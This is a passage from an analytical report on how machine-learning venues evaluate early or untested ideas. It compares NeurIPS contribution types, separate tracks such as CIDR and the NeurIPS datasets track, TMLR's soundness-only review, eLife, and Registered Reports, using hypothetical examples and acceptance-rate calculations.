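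Diaz-Rodriguez's own worked example, also hypothetical, concerns "topic inertia" in language models. Analysis of a much simplified model suggests that attention, the mechanism by which these models relate words to one another, favours a prompt's main topic more strongly as the prompt gets longer. If so, the text a model writes should resemble its prompt more closely as the prompt grows, and a flat or falling trend would refute the idea. The experiment compares three open language models with a simple recurrent network that has no attention, using prompts of 10 to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) from 200 private documents. In the imagined results, similarity rises for the three language models but not for the recurrent network.

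Diaz-Rodriguez expects reviewers today to object that the prompts are short, the models are old and there is no leaderboard gain, and argues that such demands set a "resource threshold" without adding insight into the mechanism. That seems right about the leaderboard but less convincing about the models, since it is fair to ask someone who makes a claim about language models in general to test it on a recent open model.

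The experiment also has a weakness that more computing power would not fix. A longer prompt gives any competent writer more information about the topic, so similarity might rise for reasons unrelated to attention. The recurrent network is meant to rule this out, but a simple one may write too badly to follow the topic. A strong language model without attention would be a fairer control. A reviewer following Diaz-Rodriguez's advice could fairly ask for one, because Diaz-Rodriguez objects to requests for scale but encourages questions about design.

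Under that advice, reviewers should judge whether the idea is clear, limited in scope and open to refutation, independently of the scores, and should not reject a paper mainly because it lacks a record result or a fully general theorem. They should check that each signature is measurable and follows from the idea, and be suspicious of patterns found afterwards. They should also prefer an informative experiment to a big one and give credit for reported failures. A conference could apply this advice to ordinary papers, because it doesn't require a special label or an exceptionally original idea.

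Judging papers this way still requires evidence for new ideas. The recogniser that scored 79% using a different principle would qualify only if its authors could say what the principle predicts and test that prediction.

### Who might disagree with Ideas First

The most serious alternative view Diaz-Rodriguez discusses is that authors can tune a tailored experiment, perhaps unconsciously, until it confirms a story they like. Results on a shared benchmark are harder to skew because somebody else chose the data. Diaz-Rodriguez answers that explicit signatures and controls can make a targeted test at least as rigorous. They can, but readers see only the signature that the authors chose to report. The bird laboratory might have tried shuffling, blurring and rotating the pictures and kept whichever control worked. Authors can also skew benchmark results by choosing among datasets and seeds, so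 both kinds of evidence need careful checking.

Others regard benchmarks as imperfect but necessary for coordinating a large field. Diaz-Rodriguez largely agrees, and objects only when people treat a benchmark gain as valuable in itself, without linking it to an idea.

People also disagree about fairness. If only a few institutions can afford a decisive experiment, some would address that with funding and keep the standards of evidence unchanged. Diaz-Rodriguez replies that standards which exclude most researchers also deprive the field of knowledge. This argument is strongest when a small experiment is enough to support the claim. When it isn't, the evidence is equally weak whether or not the laboratory could have afforded a larger experiment.

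Some theorists value mathematical results that were never meant to explain today's models. Diaz-Rodriguez accepts this and presents Ideas First as an addition to such work.

The last group sees machine learning as engineering, in which products and performance matter most. Diaz-Rodriguez responds that lasting progress in engineering also depends on understanding mechanisms. The field's history only partly supports this, because AlexNet's record result converted people to neural networks long before anyone could explain why the networks worked so well. Diaz-Rodriguez's published examples are also inconclusive. One is mixup, which trains a network on blends of two pictures. Its signature is that the network's output should change smoothly from one answer to the other as the blend changes. The mixup paper tested this but also reported ordinary accuracy, so its success doesn't show that reviewers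 would have accepted the idea without the scores.

### Whether a higher bar defeats the purpose

NeurIPS does not require complete validation for concept papers, but it expects more originality and significance from them. This higher bar can deter researchers from presenting unfinished papers as concept papers.

The harm from a stricter standard depends on how well reviewers recognise promising ideas. In the earlier example, 5 of 100 bold ideas were right. Suppose a stricter standard leads reviewers to accept 40% of the right ideas and 5% of the wrong ones. They would then accept 2 right ideas and about 5 wrong ones, and reject the other 3 right ideas.

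| | Original standard | Stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| Right ideas accepted | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong ideas accepted | 19 | about 5 |
| Share of accepted ideas that are right | 17% | 30% |

The stricter conference looks more reliable but misses three of the five right ideas. If a right idea does more than about seven times as much good as a wrong one does harm, the original standard is better for the field. If reviewers can't tell right ideas from wrong ones at all, the stricter conference accepts fewer papers, but the share of right ideas stays at 5%.

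The experiments with grant proposals and untested ideas give little reason to trust reviewers' predictions, though a concept paper gives reviewers more evidence because it contains some results.

Modest ideas lose out more clearly. Suppose the bird laboratory had only found a better way to measure the distance between a beak and a wing, and tested it on the same ten species. Reviewers could reject it as a general paper because it has too few experiments, and as a concept paper because it won't change the field. Diaz-Rodriguez argues that major advances often grow out of chains of small, clear steps, and the NeurIPS category doesn't help those steps get published. People who want sound new ideas published regardless of performance presumably want the small ones published too. ECCV's version is somewhat better for small ideas because it sets no explicitly higher bar, but ECCV also describes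 the category as high-risk, high-reward work.

### Negative results have to be surprising

NeurIPS also raised its standards for negative results, which have their own contribution type there but not at ECCV. A paper doesn't have to offer a remedy for the failure it reports, but it must explain the failure through proof, careful experiments or both. Reporting only that an experiment had disappointing results isn't enough. The result must also matter to many people and contradict something they commonly believe. NeurIPS gives the example of showing that a straight line can't separate two groups whose boundary is curved, which doesn't qualify because, although it is rigorous and important, everybody already knows it.

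Two of its model papers each changed how researchers thought about a large question. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a risk score can't in general satisfy several reasonable definitions of fairness at once. Zhang and colleagues showed that the accepted explanations of why classical models work on new data could not account for the success of deep networks.

Most failures are less striking. If five laboratories each spend three months adding a beak detector to a bird recogniser and find that it doesn't help, none of them has a surprising result, because nobody had a strong view on beak detectors. A sixth laboratory may try the same thing next year. Publishing the first failure could have saved the other four a combined year of work. NeurIPS has made room for the negative results that readers would find most interesting, which already had the best chance of acceptance. Routine failures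 still have no place in its main track unless somebody combines several into a broader finding.

### Choosing the label that suits you

Authors will choose the type that gives them the best chance of acceptance. Suppose the bird laboratory expects a 10% chance as a general paper at NeurIPS. As a concept paper, it expects a 30% chance that reviewers find the idea novel enough and, if they do, a 60% chance that they accept the evidence. The overall chance is then 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%, so the laboratory should declare a concept. If the chance that reviewers find the idea novel enough were only 15%, the overall chance would be 9%, and the laboratory should choose General.

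This calculation isn't dishonest, and it sends papers roughly where NeurIPS wants them. But it works equally well for a rich laboratory that could have run the large experiments and didn't bother, and reviewers can't easily tell that laboratory from one that couldn't run them. If concept papers became an easy way to get accepted, researchers who gain from a long list of publications would have a new kind of quick paper to write.

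Derczynski and Bender saw many papers at COLING under what looked like the wrong type, most often engineering experiments that authors had labelled as linguistic analysis. They left the labels alone because they couldn't think of a fair way to change them. The mislabelling seems more likely to have come from confusion than strategy, because linguistic analysis had the lower acceptance rate of the two types and people without training in linguistics may have misread its description. Reviewers were less concerned, and 69.5% of those surveyed said that all the papers they had read were under the right type.

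ECCV's rule on re-labelling guards against authors mislabelling their papers, whether by mistake or to gain an advantage, but reviewers can misuse it. A reviewer who dislikes the bird paper could declare it an ordinary method paper and then complain about the missing experiments. The reviewer must justify the change in writing, so the authors and the area chair can at least see what happened. At NeurIPS, a hostile reviewer can't move the paper to another category, but can call the idea insufficiently novel and give it a low score without having to defend a change of standard. Authors who chose the wrong category by mistake can't have it corrected there, either. ECCV's approach therefore looks safer for authors, provided that area chairs have time to read the justifications.

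A visible label could also harm a paper, because reviewers may suspect that authors who label their contribution a concept are making excuses for weak results. It is unknown whether reviewers react this way.

### No public counts by type

Neither ECCV nor NeurIPS appears to have published how many papers it received or accepted under each contribution type in 2026. ECCV accepted 2,834 of more than 10,000 submissions, according to 网易's *ECCV 2026 开幕* (2026), a Chinese news report on the opening ceremony. At the ceremony, Anna Rohrbach, one of the program chairs, broke down the papers by region and topic, but the report includes no figures by contribution type. The best paper award went to a paper on a new way to represent surface texture, which the judges praised as simple and novel. The report doesn't include that paper's declared type.

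Even a count of concept paper submissions would be useful. If authors submitted only a few dozen, the higher bar or fear of stigma may be discouraging them. ECCV could also report how often reviewers changed a label and how often area chairs agreed.

Acceptance rates would be harder to interpret, because a lower rate for concept papers than for general ones could mean either that reviewers were harsh or that the papers were weak. To find out which, NeurIPS could, with the authors' consent, randomly give some reviewers of each concept paper the general guidance and others the concept guidance. It could then compare their scores, since it uses the same form for every type of paper.

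## Separate tracks and venues for untested ideas

An early idea with its own label still competes with finished papers for conference places and reviewers' attention. Some communities have therefore set up separate meetings or conference tracks for such work. Researchers in databases, networking and operating systems have done this for decades. In machine learning, the newer tracks are for datasets, arguments and checks on published results, while new methods that don't work well yet mostly go to informal workshops.

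### Small meetings for risky ideas

The database researchers Michael Stonebraker, Jim Gray and David DeWitt started the Conference on Innovative Data Systems Research (CIDR) in 2002 to publish designs of whole database systems, which the mainstream conferences, SIGMOD and VLDB, tended to reject. CIDR describes its mission as "complementary" to that of those conferences. It encourages risky designs, lessons from building real systems, experimental studies and provocative position statements.

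For its 2027 meeting, CIDR allows six pages per paper and one submission per person, including co-authored papers. The submission limit is far stricter than ICLR's limit of 20, but it restricts authors less than it would at a field's main conference, because they can send their other papers to SIGMOD or VLDB. The committee can choose which author presents an accepted paper, and it typically picks a senior one. This gives professors a reason not to put their names on papers they couldn't defend.

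Operating-systems researchers have a similar meeting called HotOS, and networking researchers have HotNets. Both ask for papers of about five or six pages with ideas that will start a discussion, and neither expects a complete evaluation. If an idea works, its authors often publish a full paper at a larger conference later. The New Security Paradigms Workshop, which began in 1992, asks authors to explain in writing why their paper belongs there. A small group then discusses each paper at length, and the authors revise it before publication.

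Nobody seems to have tracked all the papers from any of these meetings to see how many of the ideas worked, so the evidence is mostly remembered successes. Mininet, a program that imitates a computer network on one laptop, appeared at HotNets in 2010 and became a standard tool for research and teaching. At HotOS in 2015, Frank McSherry and two colleagues showed that a simple program using a single core could run faster than several published systems that used more than a hundred. At the security workshop in 2009, Cormac Herley argued that people who ignore security advice are often being rational, because the burden of following it outweighs the benefit.

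CIDR's successes include Data Tamer, a 2013 paper that led to the company Tamr. But Xconomy's *Where the Red Book Meets the Unicorn* traces Vertica and VoltDB, two other companies Stonebraker co-founded, to papers at VLDB. Mainstream conferences evidently published some of his ideas for new systems too, so a list of CIDR's successes means little without a similar list for those conferences.

Some larger conferences have "blue sky" or "new ideas" tracks instead. AAAI has run one for speculative papers, and the main software-engineering conference has one for new ideas and emerging results. The database conference ICDE has a track for visions of future data systems. Its *Call for Data Engineering Future Technologies* asks for vision papers that explain why a use of data matters and what existing systems can't do, and excludes papers that would suit ICDE's research or data science tracks. This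 stops authors from using the track as a second chance for an ordinary paper, but a paper about a half-built system may be too speculative for the research track and too technical for the vision track.

### Whether the NeurIPS datasets track created new work

The datasets and benchmarks track that NeurIPS opened in 2021 is the closest thing to a test of whether a new outlet creates new research. Vanschoren and Yeung report in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track* that the conference had previously accepted fewer than five papers a year that focused on new datasets, and about ten others that compared algorithms across a wide range of datasets.

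Vanschoren and Yeung partly blamed review rules designed for algorithms. Authors often can't stay anonymous when they have to host a dataset publicly, so the new track let reviewers know who they were. Reviewers also need to check how the data was collected, whether it is biased and whether it will stay available, so the track required authors to document all three.

The table compares submissions to the two tracks. The main-track figures for 2021 to 2024 come from *neurips 2023 statistics* and *nips statistics* on Paper Copilot, an unofficial site.

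| Year | Datasets track | Main track | Datasets submissions per 100 in the main track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 484 | 9,122 | 5.3 |
| 2022 | 447 | 10,411 | 4.3 |
| 2023 | 987 | 12,345 | 8.0 |
| 2024 | 1,820 | 15,671 | 11.6 |
| 2025 | 1,995 | 21,575 | 9.2 |

*Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers* (Vanschoren and Yeung, 2021) reports that the track accepted 174 papers in its first year. That is more than ten times the earlier number of dataset and benchmark papers, but most of the work can't have been a response to the track. The organisers announced it in the same year as its deadlines, 4 June and 23 August, so authors had less than eight months to conceive a project, collect the data and write the paper, and many must have started before the announcement.

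Some of the work in the new track had probably been rejected elsewhere. In his slides for *Benchmarking (in) AI research*, Vanschoren says that NeurIPS had previously rejected most good work of this kind solely because of its rules on anonymity and hosting. The track may therefore have published papers that would otherwise have stayed unpublished, which is valuable even if it prompted no new research.

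Submissions to the track fell to 447 in 2022, and NeurIPS accepted 163 of them. A backlog cleared in the first year could explain the drop, but so could that year's two submission rounds. The track grew quickly from 2023, by which time researchers could have started projects with it in mind. In 2025 it received 1,995 submissions, about 850 more than the roughly 1,145 it would have received if it had grown only as fast as the main track since 2021.

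Those 850 can't all count as new research, because some authors would otherwise have sent their papers to other conferences or to data journals. Language models also became popular during these years, and people needed new tests for them whether or not NeurIPS had a track. In 2025, 84% of accepted papers introduced new datasets as part of a benchmark or evaluation, and NeurIPS noted in a post that the focus on language models was growing, as in the main track. The post also describes a survey of 851 authors, mostly about data hosting and review. Asking authors where they would have submitted without the track would help separate new research from papers that would have gone elsewhere.

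In 2026 NeurIPS renamed the track to Evaluations & Datasets and widened it to cover studies of how people evaluate AI systems. NeurIPS said this would provide a clearer venue for work that authors had previously sent to the main track. Any growth in the track that year will therefore include papers that NeurIPS deliberately moved.

The track published work that main-track reviewers might have found hard to categorise. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) studied how research communities use and reuse datasets. According to Vanschoren's slides, this line of work showed that most AI communities were relying on fewer and fewer datasets, most of them from the best-funded institutions.

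There is better evidence that the track changed how people describe data. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) compared 232 of the track's dataset papers with papers in data journals. About 65% of the NeurIPS papers discussed the limits on generalising from their data, compared with 8% of the journal papers, and 58% discussed social concerns, compared with 12%. Data journals cover many subjects where social concerns rarely arise, so the track's rules probably don't explain the whole difference.

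*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) examined dataset papers from several conferences and found that those at CVPR, the computer-vision conference, were the least likely to include annotation guidelines and quality checks. Accepted and rejected NeurIPS papers scored similarly on documentation. This could mean that the requirements had influenced authors before review, or that reviewers paid little attention to it.

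### The track becomes more like the main one

Early reviewers in the datasets track were less experienced than those in the main track, and Vanschoren worried that the datasets track's papers would become second-class. Its 2021 papers appeared in separate proceedings, but papers from 2022 onward are in the main proceedings, according to NeurIPS's *Datasets and Benchmarks* pages. The track accepted about 36% of submissions in each of its first two years and 25.3% in 2024, when the main track accepted 25.8%. According to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025), the organisers aligned the two tracks' standards to protect the reputation of the proceedings.

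Datasets were hard to rank by the usual scores, which tended to be high and close together because datasets are seldom technically wrong. The chairs asked senior area chairs to rank the papers they handled and to justify in detail any that scored below the track's average.

Some main-track habits seem to have returned as well. In the 2025 survey, a quarter of authors said that review quality needed improvement, and some of them complained that reviewers cared more about new methods than about real-world usefulness. Of the 155 reviewers who responded, 11% had judged only the paper, without looking at the data directly. In its 2026 guidelines, NeurIPS told reviewers that originality doesn't require a new method and that a benchmark paper doesn't need to beat a baseline. It also made the requirements for datasets stricter by asking for a clear account of what claims each one can support.

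### Forty position papers

A position paper argues for a view, such as that the field should change how it tests models. NeurIPS tried a separate track for position papers in 2025 and received nearly 700 submissions. After withdrawals and desk rejections, it accepted 40 (about 8%) of the 496 it fully considered. NeurIPS had planned to give a few papers special presentation formats and help communicating their message. Authors objected that accepting so few papers made the track exclusive and limited the range of views, and the organisers recommended a higher acceptance rate for later years.

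The track's review process also had problems. The organisers replaced authors' replies with a survey because they feared that authors would bully reviewers, and many authors were frustrated that they couldn't discuss changes. About 35% of reviewers didn't respond, as NeurIPS later reported, so decisions came late. The delay put authors with unusual papers at a disadvantage compared with those in the main track, and some missed deadlines for resubmitting elsewhere.

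The boundary with other tracks also caused problems. The organisers desk-rejected many papers that in effect argued for adopting the authors' own method, and NeurIPS noticed that many authors presented their submissions as "semi-technical". NeurIPS's published criteria say it may reject a position paper that clearly fits another track. The student with the 79% recogniser could present the idea as an argument about how machines should recognise birds, but the organisers could reasonably reply that it was a method paper.

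In 2026, NeurIPS adopted the main track's timetable for this track, added a discussion period for authors and reviewers, and aimed for similar acceptance rates. Submissions rose to 969. The organisers required people to write the papers themselves, allowed AI only for copy-editing or similar changes, and enforced this with a program that detects machine-written text. They decided to desk-reject 178 submissions and asked for evidence that another 123 had followed the rule.

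By its default measure, the detector flagged at least 90% of the text passages as machine-written in 42.7% of position papers and in 9.3% of a sample of papers from the evaluations and datasets track. Position papers need no experiments, so they are among the easiest to produce in bulk. A track for untested ideas would probably have the same problem unless it required at least a small demonstration.

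### A track for refutations and critiques

Conferences also need ways to correct published ideas that turn out to be wrong. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) propose a separate track for this in *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*. They point out that large machine-learning conferences have no editorial board that can withdraw a flawed paper, and they generally have no way to attach a correction.

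One of their examples is a paper that won an award at ICML 2022 for a method meant to train accurate models while keeping the training data private. Critics said the method protected privacy no better than a naive baseline, and that one assumption in its proof was stronger than the result. Critiques like this often appear as preprints, blog posts or social media threads, where no independent expert checks them. Even a reviewed critique may reach few readers. One in the online journal *Distill* had about 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised.

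Schaeffer and colleagues think main-track review is poorly suited to critiques. Reviewers who never cared about the original paper won't find its failure interesting, and a few reviewers may have ties to its authors. A separate track could check whether those authors had a chance to respond, and could link the critique to the original paper. It could also accept critiques arguing that reproducible results don't support the authors' conclusions, which a track only for replications might exclude.

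Under the proposed criteria, a critique would have to be rigorous, challenge something central to the paper and help correct the scientific record. Reviewers would also consider how influential the paper was. Like the NeurIPS rule that negative results must be surprising, this would favour the most striking corrections, although errors in obscure papers can also waste people's time.

Opponents of the proposal can argue that good critiques already get published. In 2021 Agarwal and colleagues re-examined more than a dozen prominent papers on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, and found that many of the claimed improvements weren't real. NeurIPS published the critique in its main track and gave it an award. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that some of the re-examined papers were six years old by then, so the field had already wasted much effort.

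A separate track could also encourage petty or hostile attacks, or publish critiques that are wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues mention researchers who criticised a defence against doctored images, then had to revise their claims after finding errors in their own experiments. They want authors whose work is criticised to take part in the review, which would help catch such errors but would also let people with a stake in the outcome obstruct it.

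NeurIPS took a narrower step in 2026 by making the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* describes this as the latest of several steps to reward people who check earlier results. Authors must first get their paper into *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal that doesn't require novelty, and the track's committee then lightly checks that it fits. MLRC (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, whose authors are due to present them in Sydney on 10 December. Two pairs of these papers re-examine the same original paper.

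One of the track's awards went to a critique that Schaeffer and colleagues had offered as a sample submission for their proposal. It disputes an ICLR 2025 paper about a method for choosing words when a language model writes text. A critique can therefore win recognition at NeurIPS without a track devoted to refutations. But it does not get the same recognition as a main-track paper, because reproducibility papers are not part of the proceedings, according to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*. The 16 papers are also not evidence that the new track led to additional work, since the challenge had already run for eight years.

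### Prestige and protection

Critics of separate tracks worry that employers will value papers in them less than main-track papers, and that main-track reviewers will keep sending unusual work elsewhere. Supporters reply that an unfinished idea is judged more fairly among other unfinished ideas than beside a polished paper with a long results table.

An individual author benefits from choosing a separate track if the better odds of acceptance make up for the lower prestige. Suppose the 79% recogniser has a 10% chance in the main track and a 30% chance in a track for early ideas. The early-ideas track is the better choice if an acceptance there is worth more than a third of a main-track acceptance. A separate track may not offer better odds, however, if its acceptance rate is as low as the first position-paper track's 8%.

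NeurIPS largely solved the prestige problem for datasets by publishing dataset papers in the main proceedings and accepting them at a similar rate to other papers. Submissions doubled the year after the change, although the growing demand for tests of language models may explain that just as well. The change also made the track stricter, and some reviewers again asked for new methods. A track for untested ideas would probably face the same pressure, because people would soon doubt the value of a NeurIPS paper if there were an easy way into the main proceedings.

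Low prestige also discourages researchers from writing many short papers about ideas they never meant to develop. They would have a strong reason to do so if hiring committees valued a HotNets paper as highly as a full conference paper. CIDR has tried to be prestigious from the start, and its limit of one submission per person helps keep such papers out. NeurIPS is also prestigious, but it set no comparable limit when it invited papers that need no experiments, and it received hundreds that looked machine-written.

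A separate track is most justified when the work needs a different review procedure. Reviewers of datasets have to inspect data that authors may be unable to anonymise, and reviewers of critiques have to hear from the people whose work is criticised. An untested method needs only a different standard of evidence, which a label within the main track can provide without creating a separate and possibly less respected list of papers. SIGMOD did something similar for 2025, when it merged two special tracks into its main research track but kept their separate criteria.

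It is hard to tell whether separate tracks let the main track avoid change. NeurIPS introduced contribution types in its main track five years after it opened the datasets track, so the separate track may have delayed reform but didn't prevent it. As more evaluation papers move to separate tracks, main-track reviewers will see fewer papers that offer something other than a new method, and may become less used to judging them.

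## Publishing whatever is sound, without a test of novelty or performance

A conference with a limited programme has to rank its submissions, even if it spreads them over several tracks, but an online journal doesn't. Some researchers think journals should stop ranking submissions. In their view, reviewers should check whether a paper's evidence supports its claims, and readers can judge the paper's importance over the following years. They can point out that many benchmark gains are too small to prove much, that reviewers are poor at predicting which new ideas will work, and that another committee would have rejected about half of the papers NeurIPS accepts.

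Soundness is not easy to judge either. At ACL 2023, reviewers agreed on soundness barely more than they did on excitement. But authors can respond to a complaint about weak evidence by running another experiment or claiming less, while they can do little about a reviewer who finds the topic dull.

### Two questions at TMLR

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) has used this policy since 2022. According to its home page, one of its aims is to make room for "topics that may not yet be accepted in mainstream venues".

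TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* are based on two questions. The more important is "Are the claims made in the submission supported by accurate and convincing evidence?" If the evidence falls short, the authors can add experiments or narrow the claim. The other is whether "some individuals in TMLR's audience" would want to know the paper's findings, which the authors must also explain clearly. Reviewers who are unsure whether anyone would be interested should assume that somebody would. They may not answer no on the grounds that a method isn't novel enough or falls short of the state of the art.

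Three of the four invented bird papers could pass, but the one whose record is based on leaked photographs fails. The paper on a recogniser built on a different principle qualifies with its 79% if it doesn't claim to beat the baseline. The paper on training the record holder for longer also qualifies, but it can't present longer training as a new idea, because TMLR rejects papers that wrongly claim novelty. The paper on repeating published tests with new photographs would need to draw a wider lesson, such as how far the old ranking can be trusted, because TMLR says it could reject a class report that only reruns a paper's experiments.

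The procedure also differs from a conference's. According to TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, an action editor, whose job resembles an area chair's, assigns at least three reviewers, and authors can upload revised versions during the discussion. NeurIPS judges the original submission. Cho, Kamath and colleagues (2024) give these figures in the *2024 TMLR Annual Report*:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
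|---|---|---|
| Submissions per month | about 100 | about 150 |
| Papers published | 550 | 908 |
| Accepted, leaving out withdrawn and desk-rejected papers | 66% | 69% |
| Accepted, counting them | 50% | 51% |
| Median time to a decision, conference-length papers | 91 days | 97 days |

ICLR's 2026 rates, on roughly the same two definitions, were 39% and 27%. TMLR is clearly less selective, but it still rejects almost a third of the papers it fully reviews. In *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?*, Robertson (2026) independently found a similar rejection rate of about 28%, and also found that 82.5% of decisions came later than TMLR's guidelines imply. The median paper waited 45 days after its third review instead of the expected 35. That is still fairly quick compared with NeurIPS, where the whole process took 126 days in 2024.

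### PLOS ONE and eLife

The idea is older in other sciences. PLOS ONE, which opened in 2006, publishes work from any science if the methods and conclusions are sound, regardless of how important the editors think it is. The biology journal eLife went further in 2023 and stopped accepting or rejecting papers after review. Its editors still choose which submissions to review, but eLife then publishes every reviewed paper whose authors want to go ahead, along with the reviews and a short assessment. The assessment uses fixed terms to grade the importance of the findings, from "useful" to "landmark", and the strength of the evidence, from "inadequate" to "exceptional".

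| | TMLR | PLOS ONE | eLife since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can reviewers' doubts about the evidence stop publication? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does a paper have to seem important? | No, but some readers must be interested | No | Editors choose what to review |
| Where do readers learn how important experts think it is? | Certifications for a minority of papers | Not from the decision | In the assessment of every paper |

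Under eLife's system, the paper on the 79% recogniser could appear with the grades "useful" and "solid". The leaked-test paper could also appear, labelled "inadequate", so eLife no longer requires soundness either. In 2024 Clarivate, which calculates the Impact Factor, decided to stop giving eLife one because of this policy. That matters to authors whose universities count only papers in journals with an Impact Factor.

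Authors choose where to submit, and many try a selective journal first and turn to PLOS ONE after a rejection. Comparing what these journals publish with what selective ones publish therefore would not show the effect of the rules. Better evidence comes from psychology, where some journals have changed when they decide whether to accept a paper.

### Accepting a study before the results exist

A journal that promises to ignore performance may find the promise hard to keep once reviewers have seen a disappointing table. A Registered Report removes the temptation, because the journal accepts the article before anyone knows the results. Chambers and Tzavella (2022) describe the procedure in *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports*:

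1. The authors submit their question, hypotheses, methods and plan of analysis, with any preliminary data.
2. Reviewers assess the plan and can ask for changes while there is still time to make them.
3. If the plan is good enough, the journal commits itself to publishing the article whatever the results. This is called in-principle acceptance.
4. The authors register the plan in a public archive, sometimes under a temporary embargo, and carry out the study.
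5. Reviewers check that the authors followed the plan and that the conclusions fit the evidence. They cannot reopen the argument about the question or the methods.

Authors may add analyses they thought of later if they label them as such. They can also name quality checks in advance, and the journal may refuse the article if the study fails them. This rarely happens. At three journals where Chambers handles Registered Reports, no article had failed the final stage.

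The laboratory with the new bird architecture could use this format. It would predict that its network's lead shrinks as the number of photographs grows and disappears when the pictures are shuffled. As a quality check, it might require the ordinary network to reach at least 70% with 50 photographs per species. If the ordinary network passed this check and the new one showed no lead, the journal would still publish the article. The laboratory could also point to its plan if anyone suspected it of trying several controls and reporting only the one that worked.

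Some journals judge Registered Reports on more than soundness. *Cortex* considers whether the question is scientifically valid, while *Nature Human Behaviour* also considers whether it is important to a broad audience. The format prevents journals from selecting papers by their results, but each journal decides how strictly to select them by their questions.

In 1966, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal proposed judging studies by their procedures alone. A parapsychology journal used an early version of this approach from 1976 to 1992, and *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019) presents circumstantial evidence that it reduced questionable research practices there. Psychology journals introduced the modern format, called registered reports, in 2013, and 295 journals offered it by 2021.

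### How often the hypothesis fails

The best-known evidence is from *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021), which compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

One explanation is that ordinary journals and their authors leave failures unpublished or turn them into successes by trying different analyses or rewriting the hypothesis afterwards. Another is that the two formats receive different kinds of studies. Authors may save their riskiest hypotheses for Registered Reports, where a failure doesn't prevent publication, and the format may attract researchers who were already careful. Registered Reports also include many repeats of earlier studies, although the gap stayed nearly as large when Scheel and colleagues left out direct replications.

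A rough calculation suggests that riskier hypotheses alone can hardly explain the gap. Suppose ordinary studies also succeed 44% of the time and every success gets published. For 96% of the published papers to be positive, only about 3% of the failures could have been published as failures. If ordinary studies test safer hypotheses that succeed 70% of the time, the figure is still only about 10%. Some journals require Registered Reports to have a 90% chance of detecting a true effect. Ordinary studies that met this standard would confirm only 90% of their hypotheses, even if all of them were true.

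The 96% may be somewhat high, though, because Scheel and colleagues found the ordinary papers by searching 633 journals for variations of the phrase "test the hypothesis", and papers that use it may be unusual. *Preregistration in practice* describes two other comparisons in psychology, which group Registered Reports with studies whose authors registered a plan without any promise of publication.

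| Comparison | Registered in advance | Not registered |
|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues (Registered Reports only) | 44% | 96% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | 64% | 79% |
| Toth and colleagues | 48% | 66% |

All three differences are in the same direction, but the other two are about a third as large as the first. Schäfer and Schwarz also found that the typical effect was less than half as large in registered studies, 0.16 compared with 0.36. Authors' choice of hypotheses alone does not easily explain this, unless they also chose to look for smaller effects.

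### Whether the studies are better or duller

Critics might expect advance approval to favour safe, unimaginative studies. Soderberg, Errington and colleagues asked 353 researchers to review 29 Registered Reports and 57 comparison papers (Center for Open Science, 2021, *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor*). Half of the comparison papers shared lead authors with the Registered Reports, and the other half came from the same journals and covered similar topics. Each reviewer read one paper of each kind and rated both on 19 qualities, eight of them before seeing the results.

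The Registered Reports had higher average ratings on all 19 criteria. The differences were substantial for the rigour of the methods and analysis and for overall quality. The difference in the novelty of the question was so small that ordinary papers might be slightly ahead. So there is no sign that Registered Reports are less original, and little sign that they are more original.

Comparing papers by the same authors partly accounts for careful researchers choosing the format, but a researcher may still save the best-planned project for it. Reviewers could probably often tell which paper was the Registered Report. The Center for Open Science, where both lead researchers worked during the study or before its publication, promotes the format, although Registered Reports also got higher ratings from reviewers who had been sceptical or neutral about it. All the papers had passed review, so the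 ratings can't show whether committees turned down the most original proposals, as evaluators did in the experiment with medical grants.

A randomized trial would settle much of this, and Nosek and colleagues (2022) proposed one in *NSF Science of Science Proposal*. A review of the research in psychology, *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), still called the evidence limited.

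### Why pre-registration has not caught on in machine learning

Chambers and Tzavella suggest a way for editors to judge whether their field has a use for Registered Reports. Suppose two studies address the same question with equally good methods, but one has clear, persuasive results and the other finds nothing. If the first has a better chance at the field's leading journals, the field has a use for the format. In machine learning, the first study would surely have a better chance at the leading conferences.

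NeurIPS hosted workshops on pre-registration in 2020 and 2021, where authors submitted a plan for review before running the experiments. A workshop attracts people who already like the idea, so even good results there would have been weak evidence about ordinary submissions. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) write in *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* that pre-registration has not caught on since, partly because the field moves quickly and researchers need flexibility.

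Reviewing the plan typically delays the start of research by several months, which is a serious obstacle. If the review took as long as an ordinary TMLR decision, the bird laboratory would wait more than three months, and someone might publish a better baseline in the meantime. The wait would be hardest for researchers on short contracts, though it hasn't kept junior researchers away elsewhere. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers led 77% of the proposals at four journals that Chambers and Tzavella examined.

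Registered Reports suit exploratory engineering less well. A researcher who builds a recogniser may try 200 designs, each suggested by the failure of the last, and has no hypothesis to register at the start. *Practical routes to preregistration* explains that in a standard Registered Report, authors can make only minor changes to the plan, with the editor's approval. Chambers and Tzavella, who support the format, say that it isn't designed for purely exploratory work, and *Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023) mentions that *Cortex* has a separate article type for such work. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), which models AI research and peer review as a game, also doesn't assume that researchers can pre-register all exploratory work. It treats the idea that such formats could reverse the game's bad incentives as a hypothesis.

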